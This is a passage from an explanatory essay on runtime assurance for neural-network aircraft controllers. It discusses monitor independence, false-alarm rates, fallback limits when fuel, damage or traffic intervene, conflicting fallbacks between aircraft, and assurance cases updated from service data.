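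A monitor that runs separately from the autopilot can still receive faulty measurements. Ancel (2024) describes a NASA flight-test system for drones in which the safety functions run independently of the unassured autopilot. This protects them from a software failure in the autopilot, but protecting them from a faulty measurement would require different sensors or a way to detect bad data.

The taxiing experiment used GPS, a camera and inertial sensors, which is much better, but their estimates still weren't fully independent. The vision monitor's estimate could reset the GPS monitor's position, and the inertial monitor started from the better of the two. A misleading mark on the ground could therefore cause errors in both the network and the vision monitor, and the vision monitor's error could spread to the other monitors.

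### False alarms

A cautious monitor will sometimes intervene when nothing is wrong. Suppose it checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm on one check in a million, or about once every 28 hours. If the network issues a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, the crew will see about 36 unnecessary interventions for every necessary one, and may want to turn the monitor off.

Unnecessary interventions can also cause accidents. A halt on an active runway puts an aircraft in the way of landing traffic, and a sudden turn may take it towards another aircraft. At one false alarm every 28 hours, fewer than one in 36 million could end in an accident if the total is to stay below 10⁻⁹ per hour. The full calculation is

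accident rate = (dangerous commands per hour × chance that the protection fails) + (false alarms per hour × chance that the fallback causes an accident).

Designers can require three alarms in a row before switching to the fallback. This makes false switches extremely rare if the false alarms come from random noise. It helps much less if the cause persists, as with a dirty camera lens. In the boundary example, the two extra checks take 0.2 seconds and add 12 metres to the margin.

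Control can also switch rapidly back and forth near the limit. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter, and say it can wear out the controls or make passengers uncomfortable. Guardrails blends the commands, which smooths the transition, but it still oscillates near the altitude floor. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the oscillation by giving the fallback more authority, but they chose to leave the pilot more control.

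### Functions without a simple fallback

Cofer asks whether engineers can define monitors and fallbacks "that are less complex (in terms of verification)" than the learned component. They can for a taxiing aircraft, because it can stop. Whether they can for an aircraft in the air depends on the situation and may change during a flight.

Circling is safe only while the aircraft has fuel. An aircraft with two hours of fuel can abandon a landing and try again or go elsewhere, but one with ten minutes left and every nearby airport in fog has to land. If only a camera network can find the runway, no simpler system can take over. The monitor would have to act while the aircraft could still reach a clear airport, perhaps an hour before anything went wrong with the network. The states in S, the set from which the fallback can succeed, therefore have to include fuel and weather.

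Damage to the aircraft can make the fallback unusable. An aircraft may need a learning controller, like the one NASA tested on the F-15, because its ordinary controller can't cope with the damage. A monitor could then detect that the learning controller was performing badly, but it would have nothing better to switch to.

Engineers can sometimes use a fallback that may sacrifice the aircraft. NASA developed a forced-landing system for small unmanned aircraft, alongside systems for ground avoidance and geofencing. Losing a small drone in an empty field is often acceptable, but this option is not available for aircraft carrying passengers.

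### When fallbacks conflict

An aircraft may carry several monitors, and their fallbacks can conflict. If another aircraft approaches from above while the ground is close below, the traffic monitor's fallback may be a descent and the ground monitor's a climb. NASA's design includes rules for which monitor has priority and for when protecting human life comes before saving the vehicle. Guardrails avoids some conflicts by using one manoeuvre for several limits. A level turn keeps the aircraft away from the geofence without taking it through the altitude floor or ceiling. Avoiding other aircraft would need a different, evasive manoeuvre, which Singletary and colleagues leave to future work.

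The problem is harder with two aircraft. Suppose they fly side by side towards the same boundary, angled slightly towards each other, and each has a fallback that turns away from the boundary by the shorter route. The aircraft on the left turns right and the one on the right turns left, so they may hit each other even though both monitors worked correctly and both aircraft avoided the boundary. A rule that both must turn right would help here, but only if every aircraft follows it.

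As in the vertical encounter, each proof depends on an assumption about the other aircraft. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses a planned flight test in which a neural network flies one aircraft in formation with another. The test system must be safe for "reasonable lead aircraft dynamics", meaning its speed, turn rate and altitude. The test also uses planned scenarios, only two aircraft, and a safety pilot ready to take control. These precautions are sensible, but ordinary traffic doesn't follow planned scenarios. If the lead aircraft had its own monitor, that monitor might trigger a sudden evasive turn that was safe for the lead aircraft but outside what the following aircraft's designers considered reasonable.

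### Assurance cases that change in service

Engineers can record a monitor's assumptions in an assurance case, a structured argument that connects a safety claim to its evidence. Collins Aerospace and its partners aimed to build cases that a computer can check and that cover behaviour during operation as well as design. A dynamic assurance case would also use data from service to update the argument.

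In the boundary example, the claim that the aircraft won't cross depends on the wind, the detection time and the turning time. The aircraft can record all three on every flight. If turns begin to take 3.3 seconds instead of 3, each turn uses about 18 metres more than the model predicts, and engineers can enlarge the margin before any aircraft crosses the boundary.

They can also record the total distance each turn uses, which may reveal the effects of causes that nobody listed. Ice, a worn actuator or an overloaded aircraft could each lengthen the turn. The record wouldn't identify the cause, but it would show that the assumption was becoming less reliable. European monitoring revealed the TCAS reversal problem in much the same way.

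Service data on the protection accumulate slowly. At the rate assumed above, the 500-aircraft fleet from earlier examples would produce about 1,500 dangerous commands a year. A year without a failure of the protection would support a failure probability below 0.2% per dangerous command. Supporting a probability below one in a million would take 2,000 failure-free years, so most of the evidence has to come from proofs and simulation. Every release that changes the network may also change which dangerous situations arise and how often, even though the proof about the fallback still holds.

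Updating works best for problems that develop gradually or produce harmless examples first, and an unlisted combination may do neither. Before Qantas 72, years of ordinary flight records could have shown the filter removing false readings, which would have increased confidence in an assurance case that used them. Unless someone had already thought to test for a badly timed pair of spikes, the flaw would have stayed hidden until a computer received one in flight.
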